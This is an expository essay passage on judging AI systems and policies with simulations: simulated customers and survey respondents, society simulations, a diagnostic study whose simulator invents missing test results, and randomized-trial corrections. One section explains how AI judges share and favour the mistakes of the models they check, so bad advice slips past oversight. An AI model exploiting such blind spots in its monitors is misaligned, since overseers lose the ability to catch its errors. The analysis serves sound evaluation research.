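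These successes don't contradict Ariq and Ahmad, whose result concerned different tasks and simulators. The robot rules had much room to improve because Liu and colleagues' simulated experiments began with a single demonstration per task. Davies and colleagues deliberately kept training short. Searching over a few movements at a time also gives errors less chance to accumulate, and the rule receives a new observation of the real scene before its next choice. Liu and colleagues caution that an improving rule may reach situations outside the training data of the simulator, which does not change.

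### Simulated customers and societies

Simulations of people are harder to check than simulations of robots, because a person who has lived through one version of events remembers it when going through another. Companies that build customer-service agents need thousands of test conversations, and they often have a language model play the customer. In their 2026 study *Lost in Simulation*, Preethi Seshadri and colleagues compared such simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a set of shopping tasks. An agent's measured success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

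The choice of simulated customer made a difference of 9 points, which is as large as many of the differences between agents that companies want to measure. This matters less if every agent is tested with the same simulated customer and the customer's oddities affect all the agents equally. The oddities can affect agents differently if one agent works better with the way language models write and another with the way people write.

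The best evidence for simulated people comes from randomized experiments. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, which measured 476 treatment effects in representative samples of Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memorized results cannot explain the accuracy. The model was at least as accurate as human forecasters, though it tended to overestimate the size of effects.

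Joon Sung Park and colleagues modelled individuals instead of averages in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, also from 2024. They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. For example, if a person repeated 80% of their answers, a score of 85% would mean that the model matched 68% of them.

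Proponents can make a strong case from these results. A health ministry may have forty possible messages about vaccination and money to test five. Officials have to choose the five somehow, and if a language model predicts survey effects at least as well as people do, it is reasonable to use its predictions to choose them. A poor prediction then only wastes a place in the trial, as under Ma and Zhao's remedy. Simulated people can also respond to questions that were not in any earlier survey, and testing on them exposes nobody to a harmful message.

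The case for simulating a society under a new policy is much weaker. The survey experiments measured what people said within minutes of reading something, whereas compliance with a lockdown develops over weeks as people react to the news, their neighbours and the policy itself. Simulations of societies let many language-model agents interact so that such reactions can emerge, but agents that answer surveys accurately may still interact unrealistically. For example, a small tendency to agree with others, repeated over thousands of exchanges, could produce a consensus that no real population would reach.

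Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed these simulations in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) and found that many studies relied only on subjective judgements of whether the agents behaved believably. They also found that even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that a simulation was valid for its purpose. Believability is a poor test because language models learn to write text that people find plausible. A video of a cup rising after a missed grasp looks convincing for the same reason.

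A government would have reason to set conditions before using such a simulation to judge a rejected policy. It could require dated predictions of policies that took effect after the model's training data ended, a comparison with a simple rule like the one Pathak and Shi used in Boston, and a new test whenever the language model changed. These conditions are demanding, but without them officials would have no measure of the simulation's error.

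### Tests that the patient never had

In October 2026, Microsoft AI published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that makes diagnoses by asking questions and ordering tests. The study tested the system and generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials, on the same simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

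Such a study needs a simulator because the real patient had only some of the tests that a participant might order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Harsha Nori and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which a language model called the Gatekeeper held the full case file and released a finding only when a participant asked for it. If a participant ordered a test that was not in the file, the Gatekeeper made up a result consistent with the rest of the case. Replying that no result was available would have given participants a clue that the patient's own doctors had thought the test unnecessary.

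Each invented result is a small counterfactual estimate, so physicians can judge only whether it is plausible. The direction of the error is hard to predict. The Gatekeeper had access to the final diagnosis, so its invented results might point to that diagnosis more clearly than real ones would, which would help anyone who ordered unusual tests. But if the invented results tended to be normal, they would mislead that person.

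An analyst could measure how much this matters by separating the cases in which a participant relied on invented results from those in which every answer came from the file. If the system's lead over the physicians were similar in both groups, the invented results would be unlikely to explain it. The groups might differ in difficulty, so it would be better to hide real results from the Gatekeeper, have it invent replacements and compare them with the originals. This would still test only the kinds of results that doctors had thought worth obtaining.

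The diagnosis scores are better grounded than most of the simulated scores above because the correct diagnosis came from the real case. The simulator could mislead a participant, but it did not affect which diagnosis was counted as correct. The study provides good evidence that the system can reach a correct diagnosis when it gets sensible answers to its questions, but much less evidence about how many patients would have recovered if their doctors had followed its advice. That depends on treatments and outcomes that the cases do not contain.

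### Advisors and judges that make the same mistakes

These studies use language models to play customers and citizens, keep medical files and judge robot videos, so an AI advisor and its judge may well share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

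Using a judge from a different company helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when their developers and designs differed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

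Suppose an advisor is wrong in 20% of its recommendations, and a judge wrongly approves 20% of the bad ones at random. Bad advice then gets through in 4% of all cases. If the judge instead shares 60% of the advisor's mistakes, the figure is 12%. Adding a second and third independent judge would quickly reduce the 4%, because independent judges rarely miss the same mistake. Extra judges would hardly reduce the 12% if they all missed the same mistakes, but their agreement would still make the institution more confident.

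An institution can measure this overlap on decisions whose outcomes it knows by counting how often the judge approves when the advisor was wrong. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't measure the overlap, because two equally accurate judges can differ greatly in how many of the advisor's mistakes they share.

### Letting real outcomes correct the predictions

Randomized trials allow researchers to use a learned model's predictions without trusting them. In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, Piersilvio De Bartolomeis and colleagues showed in 2025 how to do this with several language models at once. Before looking at the outcomes, each model predicts how every participant would respond with the treatment and without it. In the simplest case, the estimated effect is

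average predicted effect + average error among treated participants − average error among untreated participants

where an error is the real outcome minus the predicted one.

Suppose the real outcomes average 60 among treated participants and 50 among untreated ones, so the trial alone would give an estimated effect of 10. A model predicts 80 for everyone with the treatment and 50 for everyone without it, an effect of 30. Its average error (real outcome minus prediction) is −20 among the treated and zero among the untreated. The corrected estimate is 30 − 20 − 0, or 10. The correction removes the model's whole 20-point error because chance decided who got the treatment, so the errors in each group are representative of the errors for all participants.

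Good predictions make the estimate more precise. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, and a model predicts each person's outcome with errors that have a standard deviation of 8, the variance of the estimate falls by 36%, so the trial could reach the same precision with about a third fewer participants. This assumes that the model predicts the same effect for everyone, because predicted effects that differ from person to person add some variance.

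Bad predictions add noise, which could make the estimate less precise. To deal with this, De Bartolomeis and colleagues combine the estimates from several models with the ordinary trial estimate, using the weights that give the smallest variance. In large trials, the combined estimate is at least as precise as the ordinary one, however poor the models are. In the experiments they reanalysed, the method achieved the same precision with up to 20% fewer participants. That reduction is modest given how well the models' predictions of average effects correlate with real results, partly because individual responses are much harder to predict than averages.

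The correction needs real outcomes under both options. A government that is unsure about an advisor's proposal can get them by introducing the measure only in randomly chosen districts, and can use a simulator to make the comparison more precise. If it rejects the proposal everywhere, the second term in the formula has no data, and the government cannot correct the model's prediction.
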